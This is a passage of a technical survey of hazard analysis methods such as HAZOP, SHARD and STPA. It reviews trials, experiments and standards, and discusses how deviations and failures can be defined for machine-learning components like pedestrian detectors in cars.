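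Some apparent combinations of failures have a single cause. For example, a power cut can stop a sensor, its backup and the alarm at once. Primatech advises teams to study the process as a whole, as well as section by section, to catch such events. Baybutt thinks this review can help but cannot guarantee that the team finds every scenario that crosses sections. Fault trees have a different gap, because someone must already have identified the unwanted event at the top. If two harmless-looking deviations together produce an effect that nobody has thought of, nobody will have drawn a tree for it.

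### The dispute with STPA

Leveson's main criticism of the older methods is that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. She blames most software-related losses on wrong or incomplete requirements, and wants engineers to control interactions among the parts of a system, including the people who operate and manage it.

Leveson's main example is the reactor explosion at Moerdijk. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas, which raised the pressure in the reactor. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose above its limit. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was warming up too slowly and added more heat. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.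 She stresses that the protection devices had all worked as designed.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) makes a similar case about AI. Developers who check the training data and the model separately can overlook hazards that arise from combining them. Problems that different people each consider minor in their own part of the work can also add up to a serious one.

HAZOP's defenders can reasonably answer part of this criticism by pointing out that a deviation does not require a broken component. Leveson herself credits HAZOP with looking at deviations as well as failures. A team studying the gas outlet at Moerdijk could have applied "no" to the flow and asked what might stop it. One cause was the protection system working as intended. The team could then have asked whether the reactor might still be producing gas while the flow was stopped. The method allows these questions,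 but the belief that the catalyst was inert might have kept the team from pursuing them.

Another defence, from the Process Improvement Institute, is that most missed accidents come from incomplete studies. It estimates that 70 to 80% of major accidents happen outside normal running, such as during start-up, shutdown or maintenance. Yet more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited did not properly cover these periods. The Moerdijk explosion fits this pattern because it happened during a restart. The consultancy sells HAZOP studies and gives no data behind these estimates, but the explanation is plausible, and covering these periods properly would be a cheap improvement. It would not address Leveson's point about unsafe requirements, which can also cause accidents during normal running.

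SHARD and STPA use similar prompts, since STPA's four kinds of unsafe command are close to SHARD's list without "value". They differ most in the standard they use. SHARD analysts compare each flow with its intended behaviour, while STPA analysts compare each command with a list of hazards. For the command to close the gas outlet, a SHARD analyst would ask what happens if it comes late or when it is not required. An STPA analyst would ask when giving the command would be hazardous, even if the designers intended it. That question leads more directly to the case where the reactor is still producing gas. This advantage of STPA matters most for software, where unsafe requirements are common.

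STPA can miss hazards too, because its analysts have to name them, draw the controllers and imagine the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous. If they leave a controller off the diagram, they will not examine its commands. Nobody at Moerdijk would have learned from STPA that the new catalyst could react with ethylbenzene. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, rightly say that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness, but go too far in suggesting that a system-wide approach can provide it.

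Arguments about method cannot settle how much the difference matters in practice. Leveson cites a comparison at a fertiliser plant that favoured STPA, but she notes that there have been very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP. Many of the published ones compared experienced HAZOP teams with people who were new to STPA.

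## What trials and comparisons have found

Most of the evidence on SHARD comes from trials that Pumfrey carried out or supported while developing it. The first two trials in the table used his original version, which he then revised several times, so the trials did not all test the same version.

| System | Who did the analysis | Amount of work | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control on a frigate | Pumfrey and two company engineers | About 70 entries; never completed | Mostly questions about how the existing system worked |
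| Aircraft test and maintenance functions | Team of five, led by Pumfrey | Seven flows in two days | Confirmed a suspected hazard missing from the earlier analysis |
| Computer-assisted braking | Pumfrey and another researcher | 73 deviations on nine flows; about 300 person-hours | Serious flaws in the proposed design, which led to a redesign |
| Missile launcher interlock on a frigate | Mainly two company engineers | Two flows on the first day; no total given | Company memo recommended adopting SHARD |
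| Partly completed Airbus design | Chris Harper, an engineer at British Aerospace Airbus | Less than 1/25 of the cost of a later redevelopment | Found a problem that the project team had discovered only in rig testing |

### What the SHARD trials found

The avionics trial compared SHARD's findings with those of earlier function failure analyses. The avionics system ran tests, managed the aircraft's configuration and collected maintenance data. It did not steer the aircraft, but it could contribute to a hazard by selecting a test mode at the wrong time or reporting incorrect maintenance data. The team consisted of Pumfrey, a designer, an engineer who checked the system independently, and two people who had helped specify it.

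For the seven flows they studied, the team identified every safety-related failure in the related function failure analyses. They also confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier hazard analysis did not describe. Their record showed more clearly how one failure led to another, which helps engineers decide where to put a check.

These results are encouraging but weak. Some of the team had helped prepare the function failure analyses and would have remembered their contents. Three of the seven flows were so alike that the team could have treated them as one, which leaves five distinct cases. The extra hazard was already "suspected", so the trial does not show that using the guide words uncovered a hazard nobody had thought of.

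The trial could not establish how SHARD compares with function failure analysis in effort, because the team spent too much of its time on other things. Only two members fully understood the design notation, and the team had to search very large printouts for details. Nobody present could answer many of their questions, so they made assumptions, some of them wrong. The members still agreed that SHARD would take substantially more effort than function failure analysis even without these problems. They also thought its extra structure would make it easier for beginners.

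In the Airbus trial, by contrast, SHARD cost roughly as much as function failure analysis. The analysis cost less than 1/25 as much as the redevelopment that followed the late discovery of a problem. At that ratio, SHARD would pay for itself if one study in 25 prevented a similar redevelopment. But the trial cannot show how often that would happen, and Pumfrey considers the figures distorted by this one expensive problem. The study was also retrospective, which makes it easier for analysts to look in the right place.

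In the missile study, Pumfrey led the opening meeting without knowing the system beforehand. The participants quickly identified two concerns, the backup data link between the launchers and the way hardware failures might interact with the software that switched to it. The company's engineers were encouraged because their own analyses had already found the same weak points. This suggests that the guide words can quickly direct a discussion to the right part of a design, although the people answering the questions knew the design well. The engineers then ran most of the study themselves, but had to call Pumfrey back when they had trouble with the method.

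The braking study took about four hours per deviation, including time for the redesign and for repeating entries that design changes had invalidated. A single analysis would take less time per deviation, but a project that changes its design often would need some of that extra time too.

SHARD seems to work better when people have real questions about a system. In the gun control study, the engineers were modifying equipment that had been in service for more than ten years, and their company had few records of the reasons for its design. They easily used the guide words to ask how the equipment worked. In later studies of recently completed systems, participants' detailed knowledge hindered the analysis, and some were reluctant to re-examine parts they considered fully documented.

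All of this evidence is limited because Pumfrey invented the method, took part in most of the trials and judged the results. The industrial trials all took place at British Aerospace companies, and none included a comparison group that studied the same design without guide words.

### Guide words compared with unaided review

Two controlled experiments published in 2015 did include such a group, though they dealt with ordinary software requirements, not hazards. Participants received a specification containing 33 use cases (step-by-step descriptions of how someone uses a system) and had an hour to list events that could interrupt the steps, such as a customer trying to pay with an expired credit card.

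In two experiments, researchers randomly assigned participants either to work however they liked or to go through each step with eleven HAZOP guide words and three attributes: data entering or leaving the system, data already stored in it, and time. The first experiment involved 18 software engineering students at Poznan University of Technology. The second involved 82 professionals, of whom 64 produced usable results.

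| Participants | Method | Average share of known events found | Average steps reviewed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Unaided | 17% | 2.23 |
| Students | Guide words | 26% | 0.64 |
| Professionals | Unaided | 15% | 1.77 |
| Professionals | Guide words | 19% | 1.04 |

The "known events" are all the valid events that anyone found in either experiment. The researchers scored each participant only on the steps that person had reached. In both experiments, people using guide words found a significantly larger share of the known events but worked much more slowly.

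Multiplying the two columns gives a rough measure of how much each group found per minute. By this measure, the unaided students found more than twice as much as the students with guide words, and the unaided professionals found about a third more than the professionals with guide words. So guide words made people more thorough on the steps they reached, but they reached fewer steps. That may be a good tradeoff in safety work, where one missed hazard can matter more than many minor findings.

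Even the gain in thoroughness is hard to attribute to the guide words. Students using them spent about 94 seconds on each step, compared with 27 seconds for the unaided students, and may have found more because they looked for longer. A fairer test would give both groups the same few steps and the same amount of time. But the participants were learning the guide-word method during the experiment, so practice might make them faster.

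The low scores are perhaps the most useful result. Even the best group found only about a quarter of the known events on average, and the true share must be lower if everybody missed some events. A single person with a list of guide words falls far short of the "complete coverage" claimed in some descriptions of HAZOP.

The experiments also recorded which guide words people used. "No" accounted for about 48% of the valid events and "as well as" for less than 1%. The researchers suggested merging some of the words to save time. Merging them would need more care in hazard analysis, because the counts didn't include severity and a rarely used word might still lead to the most serious hazard. The researchers also excluded events such as slow responses, which they considered a separate kind of requirement, so the results provide little evidence of how well "late" works on a control system, where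 a slow response can be the hazard.

### Guide words applied to three robots

Guiochet's studies of robots are closer to safety practice. An analyst drew diagrams of how people would use each robot, checked them with robotics experts and other specialists, and applied HAZOP guide words to the diagrams. A colleague trained in the method then revised the analysis, and the experts reviewed the resulting hazards and recommendations. Each study took less than half a person-month. The table sums the results for the conditions of each task and for the messages between robot and user.

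| Robot | Deviations considered | Interpreted in detail | With a recommendation | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile factory robot (PHRIENDS project) | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| Robotic walking frame (MIRAS project) | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| Mobile factory robot (SAPHARI project) | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

The analysts interpreted 45% of the deviations in the first study, 30% in the second and 6% in the third. Guiochet considers the three systems about equally complex, but a different person analysed each one: an engineer, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student. The differences may therefore come more from the analysts than from the robots. The third study identified the most hazards, so a long list of interpreted deviations is not a reliable sign of a good analysis.

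For the walking frame, a safety analyst and robotics experts had also carried out a preliminary hazard analysis, an early workshop to list what might go wrong. The workshop identified six hazards, and the guide-word study found the same six and ten more. In one of the new hazards, the robot detects a problem but keeps moving instead of switching to its safe mode. In another, it gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency. That hazard came up only once in the study, when the analyst was examining the conditions attached to a task.

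This comparison is better evidence than a list of findings alone, but it does not isolate the effect of the guide words. Guiochet gives much of the credit to the diagrams, which covered every intended use of the robot. The study also does not report the workshop's working hours, so the guide-word analyst may have spent far more time than the workshop did. Experts with the same diagrams and working hours might have found some of the ten hazards without guide words.

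The number of hazards also depends on how analysts divide them. Five of the walking frame's 16 hazards involve the patient falling or losing balance. Guiochet listed falls that the robot causes separately from other falls because the two need different protection. This is sensible, but another analyst could have combined them and reported fewer hazards from the same findings.

Counting hazards can also undervalue useful work. The analyst applied guide words to another diagram, which showed how the walking frame switches between modes such as standing up and walking. This found no new hazards, but 161 of the 215 deviations considered led to a recommendation, and Guiochet notes that these recommendations differed from those from the other diagrams.

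### Teams, pairs and people working alone

HAZOP's traditional team meetings did not transfer easily to software. In the avionics trial, Pumfrey found that a team's conclusion could carry more weight than an individual's, but that the team had trouble with detailed design. Much of this work was repetitive, and members became bored. No team of a reasonable size could have known enough about all the aircraft systems that exchanged data with the one under study. One or two people could have telephoned an expert whenever a question came up, but the team had to guess or wait for another meeting.

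Personalities also affected the discussion. The designer was reserved and the user representative was forceful. As the youngest member and an outsider, Pumfrey found the meeting hard to control. The recorder had to take part in the debate while typing an unbiased account of it, and sometimes fell behind. Pumfrey recommends that the leader summarise the discussion often, and that everyone be able to read the record as it is typed.

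Two people working together did better in the braking study. One suggested an idea and the other developed it, and both wrote on a large whiteboard. Their knowledge was also complementary, since one understood cars and the other understood operating systems and computers with several processors. Pumfrey thinks their temperaments helped too, because one was more inclined to produce ideas and the other to follow the procedure through.

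When the same researchers worked alone on parts of the system, they made less progress per hour of effort. They ran out of ideas, got stuck in details and doubted whether their work was complete. Reviewing each other's contributions then took almost as long as doing the analysis together would have. This is a subjective account by two people, but it explains why a second person might save time instead of doubling the effort.

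Guiochet's robot studies seem to suggest the opposite, because one analyst did most of the work on each robot. But that analyst worked from diagrams that already contained the experts' knowledge, and other people checked the results. Pumfrey similarly advises using a full team for the broad design and one or two people for the details, and recalling the team only if the detailed work casts doubt on the team's conclusions. In both cases, the less experienced or more isolated analyst can rely on other people where wide knowledge matters most.

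The use-case experiments give an idea of what more people could add. Suppose four professionals use guide words separately and each finds 19% of the known events. If their findings were independent, their combined list would contain about 57%. The real figure would probably be lower, because people tend to notice the same obvious events, but this is still an argument for having several people look. They could make separate lists before discussing them, which would also stop one forceful member from setting the direction for everyone.

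No study described here randomly assigned people to work on the same system in teams, in pairs or alone. The evidence for pairs therefore comes mainly from Pumfrey's experience, and it is strongest for detailed software design, where he tried all three arrangements.

### Comparisons with FMEA and STPA

Some published comparisons of methods do not test which one finds more hazards. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) uses overviews and case examples to review fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA for control systems in nuclear plants. Such a review can help engineers choose a method for a particular task, but it cannot show what equally skilled teams would find with each one.

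*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) considers the four methods for an automatic emergency braking system, which detects objects on the road, warns the driver and can brake partly or fully without the driver's help. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how everyday variation in several functions can combine to cause problems.

The four methods would lead analysts to different questions about such a system. An analyst using HAZOP might ask what happens if the braking command comes late. One using FMEA might start from a radar sensor that gives no signal. One using FRAM might consider a slightly late warning on a day when the driver is also slightly slow to react. One using STPA might ask whether a correctly issued braking command could be dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

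Sun and Li evaluated the methods with the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a framework for explaining why people adopt new tools. They also discussed combining the methods. Acceptance matters because engineers will not find many hazards with a method they consider too difficult. But acceptance is different from effectiveness, and engineers could easily prefer a quick, familiar method that misses hazards.

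### MammoBot: SHARD and STPA on one robot

In the 2026 study of MammoBot, the robot that supports patients during breast X-rays, Stefanakos and colleagues applied SHARD and STPA to the same design. They first worked with clinicians, robotics engineers and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, to draw the procedure from switching on the robot to releasing the patient. They also wrote 19 initial requirements for the system.

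The diagram contained 18 actions and decisions. The team, which included legal experts as well as engineers and radiographers, applied SHARD's five guide words to each. This departs from Pumfrey's method, in which analysts study flows of information, and is closer to function failure analysis with a longer list of questions. The published table has 77 entries, out of a possible 90, because some words did not fit every item. For a purely logical decision, for instance, the team found that "early" and "late" added nothing to the other words.

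The team rated 33 of the 77 deviations as high hazards, 19 as medium and 11 as low. They classed the other 14 as annoyances, such as delays that might make a patient mildly anxious. "Early" deviations were much more likely than "late" ones to be high hazards. Seven of the 12 "early" deviations were high hazards, including moving the arms before the patient was ready and taking an X-ray before the patient was still. Of the 14 "late" deviations, ten were only annoyances and two were high hazards. Both high hazards involved stopping too late, either because the robot detected a fault late or because it responded too slowly to a request to stop.

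The ratings are rough judgements, and some are hard to reconcile. The team rated failure to repeat a poor X-ray as a high hazard because the patient might have to return. But they rated ending the procedure before taking all the X-rays as a low one, although this would leave the doctors with no image of one view.

The team then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients. They listed 35, including 19 high hazards, and seven common errors that could happen at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much or misreading a status indicator. Positioning the arms and determining the patient's posture gave both groups particularly many chances for error.

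Some hazards appear in only one of the two analyses. The SHARD analysis included faults inside the system, such as a corrupted calibration file or a stop command that reaches only some of the motors. The STPA analysis included a radiographer who approves a planned movement without checking its safety margins. SHARD also covered a robot that does not recognise a patient's request to stop, while STPA covered a distressed patient who is too frightened or unable to ask. Both analyses included taking an X-ray before the patient's posture was stable.

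Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that combining the methods revealed hazards that either one alone would probably have missed. This may be true, but the study does not test it, because they deliberately limited STPA to human actions and left out the technical faults that SHARD had already identified. A full STPA would also have examined the robot's own controllers and might have found many of the same faults. The study shows a workable way to divide the work between two methods, but its figures of 77 and 35 do not show which method is better.

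### How the MammoBot requirements changed

The team revised all 19 original requirements. They attributed ten revisions to SHARD alone, four to STPA alone and five to both. The table gives examples.

| Original requirement | Revision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands within one second | Act only when start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready; the one-second limit applies after these checks | SHARD |
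| Pause or stop immediately on request | Send stop requests through a separate high-priority channel that nothing can bypass | SHARD |
| Detect fatigue or discomfort | Check on the patient before every X-ray and major movement, with the radiographer's confirmation | STPA |
| Maintain the required posture during X-rays | Allow an X-ray only when the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready | Both |

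The first revised requirement originally specified only that the medical robot respond quickly. Applying the guide word "early" raised the possibility that the robot might respond quickly to a command it should not yet obey.

The team also added eight requirements, three from SHARD, three from STPA and two from both. One from SHARD requires the robot to wait for a minimum time after any change of posture before it plans a movement or allows an X-ray. One from STPA requires the robot to show whether it or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next step. One from both requires the system to recheck the patient's posture and readiness after any interruption.

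Some of the changes may create hazards of their own. One new requirement makes the arms go into a "low-force, low-rigidity" position after a fault or interruption, before anyone intervenes. A revised one makes them loosen automatically if the robot detects discomfort. But according to the SHARD table, loosening the arms while a patient still relies on them could make her lose her balance, so it should be allowed only when she is stable. A patient in discomfort may not be stable. The designers may intend a position that still supports her, but the requirements as written do not guarantee it. Applying the guide words "early" and "commission" to these requirements would reveal the conflict.

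Stefanakos and colleagues describe their results as a starting point for further design and testing, not as proof that the robot is safe. They worked from a model of the procedure and have not yet tested the revised system in a clinic. They also don't report how many hours the work took, so readers can't judge whether the second analysis was worth the time.

### Hazards listed and accidents prevented

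These studies mostly count the deviations or hazards people list, and sometimes measure how long the work takes. The totals are not comparable, since MammoBot's 77 deviations include delays that nobody would call hazards, while the walking frame's 16 hazards summarise hundreds of deviations. Agreement between teams is also useful to measure because it shows how much the results depend on who does the work. The Process Improvement Institute's paired HAZOP teams, described in the previous section, provide one of the few figures for agreement. The robot studies could have provided another if two analysts had studied the same robot.

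Wasted effort also gets little attention in the studies. In the use-case experiments, the researchers rejected 1,593 of the 4,024 events that participants proposed, because the events were invalid or the system could not have detected them. A comparable figure for hazard analysis would have to include unnecessary alarms and safeguards, which cost money and can cause new problems.

None of the trials measured whether the analysis prevented accidents, which would be very hard to measure. Suppose a type of machine averages one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, and a better analysis would halve that rate. After 2,000 machine-years with each design, engineers could expect two accidents with the old one and one with the new. Chance could easily reverse that result. The two designs would probably differ in other ways too, as would their operators.

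A more practical test is to compare an early analysis with the problems that later appear in testing and service. The Airbus trial did something like this for a single problem, though the analysis came after the problem had appeared. A company with complete records could do it for every problem on a project. For each one, engineers could check whether the analysts had never suggested the deviation, had dismissed it because they found no cause, or had expected it but chosen protection that did not work.

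## What counts as a deviation when behaviour is learned

Developers can rarely state a learned model's design intent for every input. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, repeat Salay and Czarnecki's argument that this is often why developers use machine learning. If they could write a full specification, they might not need a learned model.

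### Intent, parts and causes

The speed sensor in Pumfrey's imaginary car has a simple intent. An analyst who knows the timing of the pulses can calculate the correct speed and call any other value wrong. The intent of a pedestrian detector, which finds people in camera images, is harder to apply. It should report every pedestrian, but it is unclear whether that includes a person on a poster or someone pushing a bicycle. The people who label the training images have to decide, and they may disagree. The label matters because a car may use it to predict where an object will go. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, name misclassification as one factor in the investigation of a fatal crash involving an Uber car in Tempe, Arizona.

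Some learned models are easier to specify than others. According to ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete where science already explains how the inputs determine the output. A model that estimates a battery's temperature from its current might qualify. A pedestrian detector is harder to specify because no comparable theory defines what a pedestrian looks like.

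Analysts also rely on a system having parts with known functions, so that they can trace a wrong output back through them. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a road-sign detector with three such parts. One cleans up the camera image or rejects it, another draws a box around each object, and the last labels each object. Analysts can apply guide words to the flows between these parts. But if a box is in the wrong place, they cannot trace the error further inside the network that drew it, because the network's parameters do not correspond to steps such as "find the edge of the sign".

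Causes are also harder to identify. As with any systematic failure, the same image will usually produce the same miss, but the cause may be a shortage of training images of people in dark clothing, careless labelling, a training procedure that weighted all errors equally, or a mixture of these. Retraining may remove one miss and introduce others.

Analysts can easily confuse such causes with deviations. Pai (2019) pointed out in *Failure Modes in ML* that a published list of machine-learning failure modes mixed failures of the software with failures in the process of developing it. A hazard analysis needs one column for causes, such as "too few night-time images" in the training data, and another for deviations in the output, such as "pedestrian missing from the list".

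### A detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector analyses ten images a second and sends the driving software a list of the people in each. In tests, it leaves out 5% of the pedestrians who appear in the images. Whether a miss is a failure depends on which of Pumfrey's four standards an analyst applies.

| Standard | Is a missed pedestrian a failure? |
|---|---|
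| Original behaviour | No, because the detector missed the same share when it was new |
| Design | No, because the program carries out its calculation exactly as built |
| Specification | Not if the specification allows 5% of pedestrians to be missing |
| What the makers intended | Yes, because they wanted the car to detect people in the road |

Pumfrey's choice of intention therefore still works, even though nothing has broken. The analysis of effects has to start from a single missed pedestrian. If analysts wrote the intent as "detect at least 95% of pedestrians", the guide words would lead only to a fall in that percentage, and nobody would ask what the car does when a person is missing from the list. The percentage is still useful when engineers decide whether to accept the design.

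The larger problem comes at the next step, when SHARD analysts look for a plausible cause of each deviation and set aside those that have none. "The model gets some images wrong" is a true and sufficient cause of almost any error in the list, including a missing person, an extra person, a person in the wrong place and a child labelled as a post. In terms of Pumfrey's four sets, nearly every value failure that analysts suggest becomes one they expect, so this step no longer reduces the work.

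Searching for causes is still useful for the other guide words. If the whole list arrives late or not at all, the likely causes are familiar, such as an overloaded processor or a dead camera. The output format also rules out some errors. For example, a detector that can report only positions inside the image cannot place a person behind the car.

### Sorting the deviations that remain

Analysts can ask when the detector misses someone, instead of whether it could. Smith and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian in dark clothing against an equally dark background, in poor visibility. A detector with good average results may still miss such a person. Molloy and McDermid distinguish three sources of uncertainty that can help analysts look for such conditions. The model may fit its task imperfectly even when the images are good, the images may be poor because of rain or low light, or someone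 may use the model outside the situations it was meant for.

The severity of a miss depends on what the car is doing and where the person is. A miss can be fatal if the person is in the car's path but may have no effect if they are on a distant pavement. False detections matter too. Hawkins notes that a car may cause a rear-end collision by stopping for a sign that isn't there.

Frequency is more useful for learned models than for ordinary software because their error rate can be measured. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, consider it unrealistic to demand proof that a model never makes certain errors. They instead estimate the probability that it will misclassify an input drawn at random from an operational profile, which describes how people will use the system.

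The profile can greatly change the overall error rate. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If 10% of the pedestrians it encounters appear at night, it misses 2.9% overall. In a fleet of taxis that encounters half its pedestrians at night, the same detector misses 10.5%. An error rate is therefore of little use without the profile it applies to. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) adds that engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine how often a learned component will fail in ways that affect safety.

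It matters whether a miss persists, because a car has many chances to detect the same person. At 48 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in six seconds, during which the detector analyses 60 images. If the detector misses 5% of people at random, it misses a given person in about three of those images, and the driving software can fill the gaps. A detector that misses the same person out of 20 in every image also has a 5% miss rate, but the software then has no detections of that person from which to fill the gaps.

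Hawkins's example shows how a requirement can fail to reflect this difference. Engineers decide how many stop signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles, then work out the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They use the camera's frame rate and the car's speed and braking to derive a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of the images in which one is within 80 metres. Suppose they allow one missed sign in 1,000 miles and the car passes 500 signs in that distance. A detector that missed every twentieth sign in every image would miss 25 signs but could meet the 95% requirement as written. Hawkins expects later analysis and testing to refine the requirements, and a limit on consecutive misses of the same sign would be a sensible addition.

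When a model misses a pedestrian, the hardest part is detecting the error, because the resulting list of objects looks exactly like a correct list for an empty road. Molloy and McDermid call a serious mismatch between the car's picture of its surroundings and the real world a "hazardous internal system state". The driving software has to treat that picture as true because it has nothing else to check the picture against. Many models also output confidence scores, but these are often too high for inputs that were rare in training, which are the cases where a warning would be most useful.

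The table applies these considerations to some invented deviations.

| Deviation | When it happens, and for how long | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person crossing the road is missing from one image | Any conditions; a tenth of a second | None, if the software keeps track of people between images | Accept, and require such tracking |
| A person in dark clothing is missing from every image | Unlit roads at night; several seconds | Collision | Add a thermal camera; limit speed on unlit roads |
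| A person on a poster appears in the list | Near bus stops; several seconds | Needless braking; possible rear-end collision | Check whether the "person" is flat |
| A person on a distant pavement is missing | Busy streets; on and off | None unless the person enters the road | Accept, if tests show that the detector finds people before they reach the kerb |

All four deviations have the same cause, an error by the model, so a search for plausible causes would have treated them alike.

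### Accurate outputs that are still dangerous

Smith and colleagues separate three limits that analysts can easily confuse. The first is how close an output must be to the true value to count as accurate, the second is how much error the requirements allow, and the third is the safety threshold, beyond which the output could put the whole system in a hazardous state.

Suppose a model estimates a car's distance from the edge of its lane. The developers call an estimate accurate if it is within 10 cm, and the requirements allow an error of up to 30 cm. An estimate that is off by 20 cm is then inaccurate but acceptable, and one that is off by 40 cm is a failure. Whether an error is dangerous depends on the road. An estimate that is off by 8 cm counts as accurate but might be unsafe on a narrow bridge, while one that is off by 40 cm might do no harm on a wide, empty road.

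Smith and colleagues use the term "hazard contribution modes" for the ways a model's output can lead to a hazard. They classify these modes by whether the output is accurate and whether developers would have expected it from earlier tests.

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly measures its distance from old lane markings that no longer apply, and leaves its lane |
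| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts over it |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, while an oncoming aircraft follows the rules and banks right into its path |
| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothing |

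The two accurate modes are the most useful addition to a guide-word study, because a team that looks only for wrong outputs would miss them. They prompt analysts to ask whether a model that is right by its own standard could still produce a dangerous result. SHARD has no such prompt for checking whether the intended behaviour is safe.

Whether a problem is expected affects the choice of protection. Developers can try to prevent an expected problem by adding examples to the training data or changing what the training procedure penalises. For unexpected problems, Smith and colleagues rely more on runtime checks and backup functions. But what counts as expected depends on what the developers know. Once testers discover that the detector misses people in dark clothing, later misses of this kind are expected.

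Smith and colleagues offer the modes as a guide to thinking, for use alongside FMEA, and do not consider the list complete. They also assume that someone can set a safety threshold for the model. A threshold is easier to set for a distance in centimetres than for a detector that either reports a person or does not.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies in cars

The car industry divides these problems between two standards. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety and covers only malfunctioning behaviour, as UL's *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* explains. Examples are a broken camera cable or a programming mistake in the detector's software. ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies in the specification or in the performance of the parts (Simkin, 2021). The person in dark clothing falls under ISO 21448 because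 the detector ran correctly but did not perform well enough.

Critical Systems Labs, a safety engineering firm, summarises each standard as a question. Under ISO 26262, engineers ask whether they have implemented the specified function correctly, and under ISO 21448, whether the specified function is safe enough. The distinction is also useful for ordinary software, since the software that blocked the thrust reversers on the Airbus A320 would have passed the first test and failed the second. With learned models, insufficiencies become the main concern.

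ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. It also applies to some systems outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It leaves hazard analysis to engineers working on the whole vehicle, who pass safety requirements down to the AI system. Safety analysis of the AI system is therefore narrower. According to Hawkins, engineers must analyse the system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", its internal parts, to determine whether it can meet those requirements. They must also tell the vehicle's designers if it does not fully meet them, or meets them for only some inputs.

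This last duty suits learned models well. A team might report that the pedestrian detector meets its requirement by day but not on unlit roads, and the vehicle's designers could then add a sensor or restrict where the car drives itself. The qualification about internal parts is sensible, because networks are hard to look inside.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not commit engineers to one method. Its chapter on safety analysis covers techniques including HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and STPA, according to Ansys, a maker of engineering software. The document also has sections on analysing the safety of datasets and on using test results in a safety analysis. Using test results departs from purely predictive analysis. Analysts may not learn which deviations are common in a learned model until it is tested, after developers have chosen the data and trained the model.

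TR 5469 covers AI in any industry, including ordinary safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. It is guidance with no mandatory requirements, according to Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. One section applies process FMEA, a method that looks for faults in how a product is made, to model training. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies the same idea to each stage of developing a model. Analysts can then look for causes in the development process when they cannot find them inside the network.

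Most of these documents are due to change. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and in September 2026 *Road vehicles*, from the German standards body DIN, still listed a new version of Part 2 as a draft. The current ISO 21448 dates from 2022. ISO has marked the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, for revision. The specification TS 22440 will build on TR 5469. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as a set of requirements. The comment period for a draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

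### One function, new words or the whole control loop

Since the standards leave the choice of method open, safety engineers analyse learned models in different ways. Fenn and colleagues treat the model as a single "complex function" and list SHARD's five guide words as a way to study its contribution to hazards. This makes sense because the rest of the system receives only the model's output. As in function failure analysis, the driving software has to cope with a pedestrian missing from that output, whatever the cause.

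One form of protection that Fenn and colleagues examine is a simpler monitor that checks the model and switches to a backup if something is wrong. A monitor that checks only whether values are within range would not detect that the model had missed a pedestrian. One with its own light sensor could at least detect conditions in which the model performs badly. But aviation practice allows engineers to develop the complex function less rigorously than its monitor only if the monitor catches every failure condition in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for learned functions. They also note that if a conventional backup could do the whole job, people might reasonably ask why the system needs a learned model.

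Fenn and colleagues say that analysts may need more guidance on interpreting the five words and that additional words may be appropriate. They leave both to future work.

Molloy and McDermid take up that work for perception systems. They argue that the established methods are poorly suited to machine learning and to sensors that must work in difficult surroundings, so analysts need guide words chosen for these problems. Qi, Conmy and colleagues also adapt HAZOP in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, because they think learned components raise new difficulties. The guide word "value" already covers a missed pedestrian, but it doesn't prompt analysts to consider dark clothing. This is again the difference between logical and practical coverage, and adding new words has the same drawback as any longer list.

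Molloy and McDermid keep three ordinary guide words, "omission", "commission" and "incorrect", for the vehicle as a whole. Under "commission", for example, analysts consider emergency braking with nothing in the way, and from this they derive a limit on how often the detector may report objects that do not exist. They use the new guide words at the next level down, to look for reasons why the detector might report such objects.

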